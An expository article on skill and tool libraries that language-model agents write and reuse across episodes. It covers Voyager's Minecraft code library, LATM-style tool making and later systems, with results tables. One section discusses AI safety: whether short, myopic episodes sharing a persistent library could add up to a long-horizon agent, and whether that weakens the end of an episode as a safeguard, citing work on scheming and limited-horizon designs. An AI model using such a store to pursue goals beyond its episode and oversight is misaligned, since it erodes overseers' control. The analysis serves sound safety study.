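# Skill and tool libraries that AI agents write and reuse across episodes

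## What a skill library is and why its time span matters

A skill library is a store of procedures that an AI agent can look up and reuse. The agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, the software around it carries out the action, and the model reads the result and picks the next one. People write the procedures in many of these systems, while in others the agent writes them from work it has just finished, so the library grows as the agent works.

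Suppose a sales office asks an agent to merge the figures of twelve branches, whose staff write dates in three different ways. After a few attempts, the agent gets a program working and saves it as a function in a folder, with a one-line description. A month later, somebody asks for the same report. A new run finds the description and calls the function, so it doesn't have to work out the date problem again. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a November 2025 developer post from the company that makes the Claude models, describes this practice and suggests that an agent could over time "build a toolbox of higher-level capabilities". Without the folder, the second run would start from scratch, because "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company.

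An *episode* is one bounded run of an agent on a task, after which the software clears the model's working context, the text the model can see while it chooses its next action. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, describe episodes as repeated trials that each end with a reset. Product makers usually call an episode a session. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, warn that the two can differ because the user interface determines where a session begins and ends. One session may hold several attempts at a task, and one attempt may run over several sessions if the system keeps its state.

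*Horizon* also has two senses. Chen and colleagues use it for a property of the task, the number of decisions or actions needed to finish it. Writers on AI safety use it for a property of the agent, how far into the future it considers consequences when making choices. The worry about skill libraries involves the second sense. A *short-horizon* or *myopic* agent considers only results within the current step or episode. A *long-horizon* agent pursues a goal over many episodes and accepts worse results now for better ones later. An agent can take thousands of steps on a task and still be myopic if results after the task ends don't influence its choices.

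A *skill* is a stored, reusable procedure that an agent can retrieve and apply in a later episode. A skill in the form of a callable function is a *tool*, though authors draw this boundary differently. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills for agents, reserves "tool" for a single primitive, such as a web search, which a skill may call among other things. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) classes the same Python function as a tool if somebody supplies it ready-made, and as a skill if the agent proposed it, revises it from experience and maintains it. A *skill library* is a store of skills together with the rules for adding, finding, changing and removing them. Its skills are *self-written* if an agent composed them and *curated* if people wrote or selected them. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it files, prompts and functions to call, and loads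 its skills.

The idea is older than language models. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues gave the name *option* to a course of action that lasts many steps. They defined an option by the states in which the agent may start it, the policy that picks actions while it runs, and the condition that ends it. Their option for opening a door can start only where there is a door, consists of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and ends once the door is open.

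Jiang and colleagues adapt this scheme to language models and write a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition for using the skill, π is the procedure itself (code, text or a trained controller), T is the condition for stopping, and R is a callable interface with a name, a list of inputs and a description of the output. For the sales function, C would be "use this on branch sales files", π the program, T the point where the program returns a merged table or an error, and R the function's name, inputs and output. R has no counterpart in the options framework, where a higher-level policy picks options implicitly, whereas a language model or another skill has to call a skill by name.

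### How a library changes

A skill library works in a loop. An agent acts on a task and leaves evidence of what worked or failed. From that evidence, the agent or a second model proposes a candidate skill, which must pass an *admission check* to enter the library. Depending on the system, the check may be a unit test, a trial run in the environment, an analysis of the code without running it, or another model's verdict. If the candidate passes, the harness stores it with a description. In later episodes, *retrieval* selects which stored skills the agent sees. Using a skill produces new evidence, which the system uses to revise the skill, merge it with a near-duplicate, or remove it.

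Write L(t) for the library as it stands after episode t. Episode t+1 begins with some part of L(t) in view and leaves L(t+1) behind. In slightly simplified notation, Li describes the step as

L(t+1) = U(L(t), τ(t), r(t))

where τ(t) is the trigger, such as the end of a task, a failure, a timer or a user's edit; r(t) is the signal that guides the change, such as a task reward or a written critique; and U is the rule that turns the two into edits. Li distinguishes ten kinds of edit, adding a skill being only the most obvious, and works through a maintenance cycle in which a single update patches an ambiguous step in one skill, merges two routines that do the same thing, and quarantines a third that has proved of little use. Each edit is itself a candidate. If it fails the check, the old version stays or the system marks the candidate for later review.

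A static library changes only when its maintainers issue a new release. L(t+1) = L(t) after every ordinary episode, so earlier episodes cannot affect later ones through the library. A library whose check admits everything does change, but only by growing. In the controlled tests that Li reviews, picking the right skill from a flat list gets worse somewhere between tens and hundreds of entries, because each new skill is also a new distractor. Removal and rollback therefore matter as much as addition. One surveyed system, PSN, reverts its own improvements if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

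In the formula, L(t) depends on L(t−1), which depends on L(t−2), and so on back to the first entry. If the model stays the same and the harness clears the context after every run, episode 3 can affect episode 40 only through the library or through traces it left in the outside world.

### Code, written instructions and packages

The reliability of a stored skill depends on its form. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores skills as JavaScript functions. Given the same inputs and surroundings, such a function does the same thing every time, so an engineer can test it once and put some trust in the result. Jiang and colleagues note that these functions are also brittle, because a change to a web page or programming interface can break them. Testing a function also doesn't ensure that the model will use it correctly, since the model still decides when to call it and what inputs to give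 it.

Written instructions are easier to adapt to a new situation than code, and people can read them without knowing how to program. But Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a programming model for agents, point out that nothing stops a model from skipping a step in a written skill or abandoning the procedure. Even a model that mostly follows the text will vary from run to run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. One successful run in an admission check therefore provides rather little information about a written skill, and much less than it would about a function.

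Mixed packages put prose and scripts in one folder, which the widely used format built around a SKILL.md file allows. The prose covers judgement and unusual cases, and the scripts handle steps that should never vary. Jiang and colleagues see conflict between the two as the weak point, because the model then has to pick one and may not pick the same one each time.

The three forms shade into one another, and Zhao and colleagues illustrate the range with the task of reviewing a proposed change to a program. In the first version, the whole skill is a request to a model to apply a checklist. In the second, ordinary code picks out the risky files and asks a model for notes on each. In the third, code runs a set of checks on every file and calls no model. Their system's compiler enforces the input and output types of all three versions. Only the third version also fixes the steps between input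 and output, and it is the one that cannot adapt to a change its programmer did not foresee.

### What a library is not

A language model also stores procedures in its weights, the numbers set during training. A person can read, edit or delete a skill file, or give it to a different model, but nobody can do this with a single procedure stored in weights. Weights affect everything the model produces, while a skill affects only the episodes that retrieve it. The distinction is not absolute, since Li counts small trained additions to a model as one kind of skill, and some systems occasionally train a model on what their library has accumulated. Usually, though, an agent with a library gets better or worse without any change to its weights.

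A skill library also differs from a log of past conversations. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service for long tasks that records every event in order in a log outside the model's context, which the company calls the "session". After a crash, a new harness can read the log and carry on from the last entry. The log holds everything that happened, with no check on what is worth keeping, whereas a skill holds instructions for doing something. Li's test for a skill is whether a later agent can call it. A new run could work out from a transcript of the sales run how the old one had handled the dates, but it would have to read the whole transcript again. Many systems make their skills from logs.

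### Short episodes and a store that outlasts them

Some designs for safe AI use the end of the episode as a deliberate limit. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes BoMAI, a learning agent that works in a closed room, where opening the door ends the episode. A plan to gain power in the outside world is useless to the agent because the episode's rewards are final before the plan could succeed. This argument holds only if the agent's learned model of the world reflects this fact. Otherwise, the agent may still act as if outside events could raise its reward.

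Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) limits an agent in another way, by letting it act indefinitely but plan only N steps ahead. The agent never starts building a capability whose benefits would take more than N steps to arrive, so its overseers have less to foresee. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future also do no immediate harm. *MONA* (2025) is more cautious about training with a short horizon. It describes the length of the horizon as a trade-off between performance and safety, and acknowledges that it has no proof of safety. An agent that looks M steps ahead may stumble on the set-up for a longer exploit because that set-up happens to be rewarded in the short run, and then use the exploit. According to *MONA*, this is highly unlikely in the real world without explicit planning. A skill library could make it more likely, because an admission check that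 tests only for success keeps whatever worked, even by luck, and makes it available to every later episode.

Writing a skill looks like the kind of investment that Holtman's planner never makes, since it takes time and computation now and helps, if at all, only in a later run. A myopic agent has no reason of its own to write one, so something else must lead it to do so. The prompt may include an instruction to write skills, or training may have rewarded the habit. The harness may also save any code that worked, in which case the skill is a by-product and takes almost no extra time or computation during the episode.

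Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines the *incentivised episode* as the span of time over which training rewards or penalises a model for the consequences of its actions. This span may differ from what a user would call an episode. If training rewards a model in one task for a skill it wrote in the previous task, the incentivised episode covers both tasks, even though the software cleared the context in between. *Scheming AIs* argues that training puts no direct pressure on a model to have goals that reach beyond the incentivised episode, whether that lasts five minutes or a month, but that longer ones probably raise the chance of such goals at least somewhat. Relying on this argument requires knowing how long the incentivised episode is, and a skill library can lengthen it even if the length of each run stays the same.

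*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Salesforce that spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning. The controlling model woke 211 times and its context was reset 47 times. Its weights never changed, but what it wrote to files early on altered what it did later. For example, a worker process that was supposed to watch a running job stopped before the job did, which risked leaving expensive machines idle. After the first such failure, a rule against it was added to every worker's written brief. After the second, the rule became a guard in the harness that prevents such a worker from stopping, and the failure did not come back. Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof from a single deployment. A person set the long-term goal, checked in once a day, and answered the agent's questions,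 while the harness kept the goal and the answers in files across the resets.

Most skill libraries store procedures but no long-term goal, which makes it harder to judge whether short-sighted episodes and the library they share can together form a long-horizon agent. A library can grow without any planning. But if episodes keep giving up some performance on their current tasks to write better skills for later ones, something in the system may be planning, and it matters where that tendency comes from. This question is important to people who rely on the end of an episode as a safeguard, because clearing the context ends the run but leaves the library, L(t), in place for the next one.

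## Voyager: a Minecraft agent that stores its own code

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to the video game Minecraft, where it played without human help and saved the code that worked. Jiang and colleagues treat the system as the canonical example of a library that grows by itself. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, traces that field's skill libraries back to Minecraft.

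Minecraft is a world made of blocks, with no fixed story or ending. Players dig up materials and craft tools from them, and each tool gives access to the next material. In this progression, called the technology tree, a wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamond. Voyager plays by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library that controls a Minecraft character, and reading the results as text, rather than by pressing keys and looking at the screen. GPT-4 writes the programs, and its weights stay the same throughout.

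### Proposing tasks, writing code, storing skills

Voyager uses GPT-4 for three jobs, each with its own prompt. GPT-4 uses the curriculum prompt to propose the next task. This prompt includes the overall goal, "discover as many diverse things as possible", and the character's inventory, health, position, surroundings, and completed and failed tasks. The next task should be new and interesting but not too hard, so a character in a desert should collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds background by generating and answering questions about the game. The prompt forbids building, planting, placing and trading tasks because text about the character is often not enough to tell whether they succeeded.

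GPT-4 receives the action prompt and writes a program to carry out the task. The prompt contains basic functions that the researchers wrote, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `smeltItem`, along with the five stored skills that seem most relevant. The harness runs the program and collects messages from the game, for example that the character is two planks short, and any errors from the JavaScript interpreter. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, got an error because the game has no such item, and switched to a wooden axe in the next version.

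A separate instance of GPT-4 acts as the critic. It receives the task and the character's state, judges whether the program succeeded, and gives advice if it failed. The next round uses this advice, the errors and the old code. After four rounds without success, the harness adds the task to the failed list and gets another from the curriculum, which may propose the failed task again later.

Voyager adds a program to its skill library only if the critic judges that the program completed its task. The critic relies on indirect evidence, mostly the inventory. According to an example in its prompt, a piece of rotten flesh counts as proof that the character has killed a zombie. Wang and colleagues found that the critic sometimes did not accept string as proof that the character had killed a spider, so Voyager rejected a program that had worked.

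If the critic approves, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the function in at most six sentences. The harness converts the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and stores the code under it. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The harness embeds the suggestion together with the latest feedback from the game and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings. In 309 test cases, the right skill came first 80.2% of the time and was among the first five 96.5% of the time. A single model both writes and uses the functions, whereas some later tool-making systems use different models for the two jobs.

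### A wooden pickaxe becomes part of a larger skill

Combining the worked examples in Voyager's prompts shows how a typical skill is created. Early in the game, the character has a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, and the curriculum proposes "Craft a wooden pickaxe". Suppose the first program ends without crafting anything. The critic compares the task with the inventory, reports a failure, and points out that a pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks. GPT-4 uses this feedback to rewrite the program. The new program crafts a pickaxe, the critic approves, and the harness stores `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

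A later task in the curriculum is to mine cobblestone. Retrieval puts `craftWoodenPickaxe` into the action prompt, and GPT-4 uses it in a new function, `mineCobblestone`. This function checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe and calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if there is none. It then equips the pickaxe, explores until it finds stone, and mines eight blocks. Once the critic approves it, `mineCobblestone` is added to the library, and later programs can call it without any code for making a pickaxe. The action prompt includes the line "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions", so the function should be generic and check for the items it needs.

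The functions in the library do not always follow this instruction. Wang and colleagues print five examples, and one of them, `craftWoodenPlanks`, fails in the case the instruction is meant to cover. The function searches the inventory for a log and mines one if there is none. But it then chooses the type of plank from the result of the first search, which found nothing, so it stops with an error. A second call would work, because by then the character has a log. The function probably passed its check because the character was already carrying one. Other examples have names such as `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`, which suggest that GPT-4 wrote each for a single request.

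### What the library added within one run

Wang and colleagues ran each method three times, for at most 160 rounds of writing and running a program (prompting iterations) per run. They compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, three general designs for language-model agents that they adapted to the game. None of the three has a skill library. Voyager collected 63 different items on average, about 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the next best. The item lists in the paper's appendix show 63, 58 and 67 items for Voyager's three runs, and 11, 22 and 25 for AutoGPT's.

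The technology tree comparison includes a version of Voyager without its library. The table gives the average number of iterations needed to make the first tool of each kind, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |
| Voyager without library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
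| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | none (0/3) |

The library makes almost no difference to the early milestones, and the version without it reaches stone tools slightly sooner. The difference at iron tools is smaller than the variation between runs. At diamond tools, the library's advantage is one successful run out of three. Voyager without a library needs 7 iterations to make a wooden tool and AutoGPT needs 92, so most of Voyager's lead over AutoGPT must come from its other parts.

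Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced other parts one at a time. When they replaced the curriculum with one that picked tasks at random from 101 items Voyager had previously obtained, the number of items obtained fell by 93%, because many of the tasks were impossible when they came up. Removing the critic cut the number by 73%. Voyager obtained 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. The version without a library tended to level off late in a run, which fits the table, since a library helps little until it contains something worth reusing.

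These runs do not isolate the library's effect on later tasks. Each call to GPT-4 starts from a fresh prompt, but the harness keeps the lists of completed and failed tasks. The character keeps its inventory, even after it dies, and the chests it has filled stay where they are. Voyager without the library therefore still benefits from most of what it did before.

### The new-world test

To test how much the library helps on its own, Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, put it in a newly generated world, and gave it four unseen tasks: making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and filling a bucket with lava. Each version had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 iterations. GPT-4 split each task into smaller goals for both Voyager and AutoGPT, in place of the open-ended curriculum. Earlier play could therefore help only through the stored functions.

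| | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 19 ± 3 (3/3) | 18 ± 7 (3/3) | 21 ± 5 (3/3) | 18 ± 2 (3/3) | 12/12 |
| Voyager without library | 36 (2/3) | 30 ± 9 (3/3) | 27 ± 9 (3/3) | 26 ± 3 (3/3) | 11/12 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | none (0/3) | 30 (2/3) | 4/12 |
| AutoGPT | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | 0/12 |

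The library made Voyager faster on all four tasks, saving between 6 iterations (lava bucket) and 17 (diamond pickaxe), or roughly a fifth to a half. With three attempts per task, only some of these differences are convincing. The compass results, 18 ± 2 iterations with the library and 26 ± 3 without it, hardly overlap. The lava bucket results, 21 ± 5 and 27 ± 9, overlap a good deal, so that difference could be luck. The best evidence that the library helps is that Voyager was faster with it on every task.

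The library improved Voyager's success rate much less, from 11 out of 12 to 12 out of 12. GPT-4 had learned a lot about Minecraft in training, so it could usually write the necessary code again within 50 iterations. The tasks were also less novel than they sound. All of Voyager's earlier runs had produced iron, and one had produced gold and redstone, the materials for the sword and the compass. The test measures how well old functions work in new combinations.

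Across the four tasks, the library saved about 11 iterations per task. If building it took a full run of 160 iterations, the agent would need roughly fifteen such tasks to save as many iterations as it had spent. The library itself took fewer than 160, though, because the agent was also exploring the world and collecting items during that run, and the stored functions were a by-product.

The AutoGPT rows show how the library works for an agent that had no part in writing it. AutoGPT solved nothing alone but succeeded in four of twelve attempts with Voyager's functions. Code written under one harness can therefore help an agent under another harness do things it could not do before. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so the test doesn't show whether a library also works for a different model. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OpenKAGE*, a system in which groups of Minecraft agents share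 what they learn. They passed one group's skills and written experience to a new group on another model, and the new group survived better and got further.

Voyager without the library solved 11 of the 12, far more than AutoGPT solved with it. AutoGPT marks a smaller goal as finished when its program ends without an error, even if the character gained nothing. Voyager's critic checks what the character has. On these tasks, checking the outcome seems to have helped more than having the stored code.

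### Voyager on newer models

Voyager's code is public, and several groups have rerun or rebuilt it. In *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) ran it six times with GPT-5-mini, a much newer model than GPT-4. Voyager made a wooden tool after 6 iterations on average and an iron one after 34, and it reached diamond in two of the six runs, matching the original's one in three. With a small open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, it reached diamond once in six runs. Yuan and colleagues rebuilt Voyager on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and ran it with 30 agents for 30 game days each. No agent obtained obsidian, the material that comes after diamond tools, or entered the Nether, the game's second world.

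The library seems to be part of the reason for this ceiling. Wang and colleagues had argued that storing skills as code protects an agent from forgetting. Shi and colleagues checked this by retesting Voyager on tasks it had already mastered as it learned new ones, and its success rate on the old tasks fell quickly. The stored code does not change, so the cause is probably which functions Voyager retrieves as the library grows, or the new code that the model writes around them.

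Skills also build on one another less than the pickaxe example suggests. In the runs on Qwen3-Coder-Next, hardly any of Voyager's skills were called by another skill. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, found much the same in Crafter, a simpler survival game modelled on Minecraft. They measured the share of all possible calls between functions that existed in the final library. It was 0.0005 for Voyager and 0.149 for their own system, in which a coding agent regularly reviews past runs and edits or deletes functions. Their rules were harder on Voyager than the original ones, because it could not go back and retry a failed skill from the same position. Even so, its library grew until it no longer fitted into the model's context. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of build-up "skill debt", by analogy with the technical debt of neglected software.

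Later systems mostly change what happens to a skill after it enters the library. When a task fails, Shi and colleagues' system, PSN, follows the chain of function calls to find the one at fault and repairs it. It changes functions with a good record less often, and it merges duplicates. PSN made a diamond tool in all six runs, after 35 iterations on average. Without the repair step, it failed to make one in any of three runs. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 reorganise a finished Voyager library of 58 skills in one pass. The reorganised library solved 69% of a fixed sequence of tasks, against 85% for PSN, which reorganises its library during play.

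Yuan and colleagues attach a count of successes and failures to each skill and show the model the skills with the best records. They also remove the ready-made functions for jobs such as gathering and smelting, so the agents have to write their own. Voyager came with `smeltItem` and `killMob`, so part of what looks like its own competence was its researchers' work.

In *Odyssey*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) instead supplied the whole library by hand, with 40 basic functions and 183 larger ones. They kept Voyager's method of retrieving the five closest matches. Their `mineDiamond` calls `craftIronPickaxe` if the character has no iron pickaxe, and that function in turn checks for the materials it needs. The library's code obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 trials. Since people have already done the difficult programming, a small model is enough to choose among the functions.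 Liu and colleagues estimated that one experiment with the original Voyager on GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars. Odyssey's agent does not add to its library, so it lacks the growth that made Voyager interesting.

### Where the long-term purpose sits

Each GPT-4 call in Voyager handles a single prompt, and most calls concern only the current task. The long-term direction comes from text that people wrote and the harness repeatedly inserts into the prompts. The curriculum prompt includes the goal of discovering as many things as possible, and the action prompt includes an instruction to write reusable functions. GPT-4 received no reward for skills that turned out to be useful later, and it didn't decide to save them, because the harness stores any program that the critic approves. The only extra work done during a task for the sake of later ones is writing a little more code to make the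 function more general.

Smyth and Suglia (2025) come close to testing this point in *VoyagerVision*, although they had a different aim. They wanted Voyager to build structures, which the original could not do because it had no way to see them. They added a screenshot of the character's view to all three prompts and moved the system to GPT-4o, which accepts images. They also changed the goal in the curriculum prompt to "build as many diverse things as possible" and replaced the lines that discouraged building with encouragement. The same system then began to propose poles, walls and pyramids. Over twelve runs of 50 iterations, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures per run.

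Changing the goal had a larger effect than adding images. With the original goal and only small changes to the prompts, GPT-4o took 25 iterations on average to make an iron pickaxe and succeeded in two runs out of three. With screenshots added, it took 27 iterations and again succeeded in two runs out of three. Both versions were slower than the original Voyager on GPT-4, perhaps because Wang and colleagues had tuned their prompts to that model.

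Smyth and Suglia also checked the critic's verdicts by hand in a separate test with 50 attempts at five set structures. The critic marked 20 attempts as successful, and 18 of them were. The other two were both pyramids. In normal play, each such mistake would add a broken function to the library, where later tasks could retrieve it.

Stronger models need much less of Voyager's components. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents into a new world with a one-paragraph goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the closest thing the game has to an ending. The researchers supplied no curriculum, skill library or game-specific functions beyond Mineflayer and its route-finding add-on. The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. They wrote 42 helper functions and kept them available between programs. One agent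 warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting, and all four used a helper function with the fix, in 655 programs in total. This was a single run on Easy difficulty, and Mineflayer reveals things that a human player cannot see, such as ore behind solid rock.

The agents' general instructions, which are the same for every environment, told them to build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory. The curriculum and the separate critic were gone, but people still supplied the goal and the request to write for reuse. That goal, killing the dragon, can be completed, and afterwards the team ran only 56 more programs in about a day. Voyager's goal is open-ended. The published outline of its program is a loop with no exit, and in the experiments it stopped because the researchers had set a limit of 160 iterations.

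## Tool-making language models: one model writes, another uses

In Voyager, GPT-4 both wrote the functions and used them. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits these jobs between two models, a method known as LATM. GPT-4, then a strong and expensive model, writes a Python function for a type of problem, and the much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo uses it on later problems of the same type. Writing a general function is harder than calling one, but GPT-4 has to do it only once for each type of problem.

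### Making a tool from six examples

GPT-4 first receives three solved examples of a task and the request "Please write a generic Python function to solve this type of problems". The harness runs the function. If it crashes, the harness adds the error message to the conversation and GPT-4 tries again, up to three times.

GPT-4 then receives three more solved examples and writes a test for each. Each test turns the question into a call to the function and compares the result with the known answer. If a test fails, GPT-4 may rewrite the call but not the function, again with up to three retries. The harness abandons a tool that still fails. The tests also provide worked examples of how to turn a question into a call.

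In the last step, GPT-4 combines the function and these worked examples into a single text, the wrapped tool, which becomes GPT-3.5's prompt. For each new question, GPT-3.5 writes one call to the function, and the Python interpreter runs it to get the answer.

Three tests are a weak check, because a function that gives the right answer 80% of the time would pass all three about half the time. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also used error messages to correct a mistake in only 2 of their 60 combined attempts at making a tool.

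One of the tasks is a logic puzzle. A shelf holds a white, a green, a brown, a gray and an orange book. The gray book is to the right of the orange one, the green book is second from the right, and the brown book is to the right of the white one and to the left of the orange one. Which book is third from the left? GPT-4's function, `find_order`, takes a list of objects and a list of conditions, tries all 120 orders, and returns the first that meets every condition. GPT-3.5 only has to list the books and translate each clue into code, so that the first clue becomes `order.index("gray") > order.index("orange")`. The function returns white, brown, orange, green, gray, so the orange book is third from the left.

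The code now does the search, but the model still has to translate the clues, and one mistranslated clue can make the answer wrong. This is probably why GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on this task than on any of the others, even with a correct function.

### Caching a method instead of an answer

Some services save a model's answers and return them when someone asks nearly the same question. A saved answer to the book puzzle is useless once the clues change. Cai and colleagues propose a *functional cache*, which saves the function `find_order` instead, so one entry covers every puzzle of this type.

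A third model, the *dispatcher*, reads each incoming question along with descriptions of the stored tools. If a tool fits, the dispatcher sends the question and the tool to the cheap model. If none fits, a strong model or a person solves the question. The harness keeps these questions until it has enough to make a new tool.

Cai and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the dispatcher and tested its two decisions separately. It picked the right tool for 95% of questions and correctly judged whether a question needed a new tool 96% of the time. The test was fairly easy because the tasks were very different from each other, such as sorting words and scheduling meetings.

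### Accuracy and cost

The experiments covered six tasks with 240 test questions each. Besides the logic puzzles, the models tracked objects through a series of swaps, closed open brackets in the right order (the Dyck language), sorted words, found a number from its remainders (the Chinese remainder theorem), and found the earliest meeting time that suited two people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Alone" means that the model reasoned step by step in the first four tasks and answered directly after a few examples in the last two. GPT-4 wrote all the tools. C is the price of one GPT-4 call, and c is the price of one GPT-3.5 call.

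| | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with tool | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Dyck language | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
| Word sorting | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Chinese remainder theorem | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Meeting scheduling | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 100.0 |
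| Order of cost for n questions | nc | nc + C | nC | nC |

Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-3.5 scores 38% alone and 95% with the tools, while GPT-4 scores 66% alone and 96% with them. With a good tool, it hardly matters which model uses it. These tasks suit the method, though, because a short program can solve each of them exactly.

Weaker models did worse with the same tools. The next table compares the percentage of correct answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and older OpenAI models. Prices are from 2023, per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words).

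| Tool user | Price | Logic | Tracking | Dyck | Sorting | Remainders | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.002 | 79.7 | 99.6 | 92.2 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | $0.02 | 58.2 | 100.0 | 35.8 | 60.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| davinci | $0.02 | 11.6 | 62.1 | 16.4 | 26.6 | 99.6 | 62.9 |
| curie | $0.002 | 6.5 | 20.7 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 93.1 | 59.1 |
| babbage | $0.0005 | 11.6 | 16.4 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 75.0 | 23.2 |
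| ada | $0.0004 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 0.0 |

The model that writes the tools must also be capable. GPT-3.5 produced a valid tool in all five attempts at each of the Dyck language, word sorting and remainder tasks, but in none of its attempts at the other three. Its functions often worked only on the examples it was given. GPT-4 succeeded in three or four of five attempts at each of those harder tasks.

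GPT-3.5 also did better with GPT-4's code tools than with its written reasoning. It solved 36.8% of the logic puzzles and 63.2% of the tracking questions when given the reasoning as an example, compared with 79.7% and 99.6% when given the tools.

### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose that making a tool takes k calls to GPT-4. Answering n questions then costs kC + nc with the tool and nC with GPT-4 alone, so the tool is cheaper when

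n > kC / (C − c).

Cai and colleagues put C, the price of a call to the tool maker, at over 15 times c, the price of a call to the tool user. At exactly 15 times, the break-even number of questions is 15k/14, barely more than k, the number of calls it took to make the tool. Making a tool takes at least three calls, one for each step, and nine if GPT-4 uses every retry. If, in addition, only three attempts in five succeed, as in the logic puzzles, the average is 15 calls per working tool.

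| GPT-4 calls to make the tool | Tool is cheaper from question | Cost of 240 questions with tool | Cost with GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 285c | 3,600c |
| 9 | 10 | 375c | 3,600c |
| 15 | 17 | 465c | 3,600c |

This calculation treats all calls to a model as equally long, although the calls that make a tool carry the whole conversation so far. The dispatcher adds a cheap call per question, which moves the break-even point very little. The cheaper answers are also not always as good, since GPT-4 alone beats GPT-3.5 with a tool on the logic puzzles. The most important assumption is that the same type of question will keep coming, because making the tool costs more than it saves if only two more puzzles arrive.

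### CREATOR, CRAFT and TroVE

In *CREATOR*, developed at the same time, Qian, Han and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write a tool for a problem, decide how to call it, run the code, and repair it if it failed. Separating the general method from the details of the problem helped CREATOR solve 59.7% of the competition problems in the MATH test set, against 53.9% when ChatGPT wrote and repaired ordinary programs. But the same model wrote and used the tools, and it normally made a new one for each problem, so there were no savings from reuse.

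CRAFT came closer to a real library. According to the survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), CRAFT collects GPT-4's code solutions, turns them into more general snippets, and retrieves the relevant ones for a new task.

TroVE builds its toolbox while answering questions, without a separate tool-making stage, but later evaluations of it were discouraging. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) reran it on MATH, ended up with only 15 learned functions covering three of the seven subjects, and found that library learning usually lowered accuracy. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) found that sampling more answers from the plain model can match or beat the toolbox with the same amount of computation. Competition problems vary much more than 240 versions of one puzzle, so a stored function probably has few chances to be reused.

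### Strong writers and weak users in 2026

*ToolSmith* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the division of labour to agents that answer questions about images by searching the web. The agents start with eight hand-made tools, such as web search and text recognition. The system looks for failures that a missing tool might explain, and GPT-5 writes Python tools to fill the gaps. Each new tool must run without errors on a dummy input and pass a code review by a language model. Neither check tests whether the tool leads to correct answers.

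Tools written by GPT-5 raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, from 47.9% to 50.1% on three sets of questions. They raised the average score of the larger Qwen3-VL-32B from 55.5% to 57.1%, and GPT-5's own by one point. GPT-5's contribution was modest compared with the eight hand-made tools, which had already added about 25 points to the 8B model's score.

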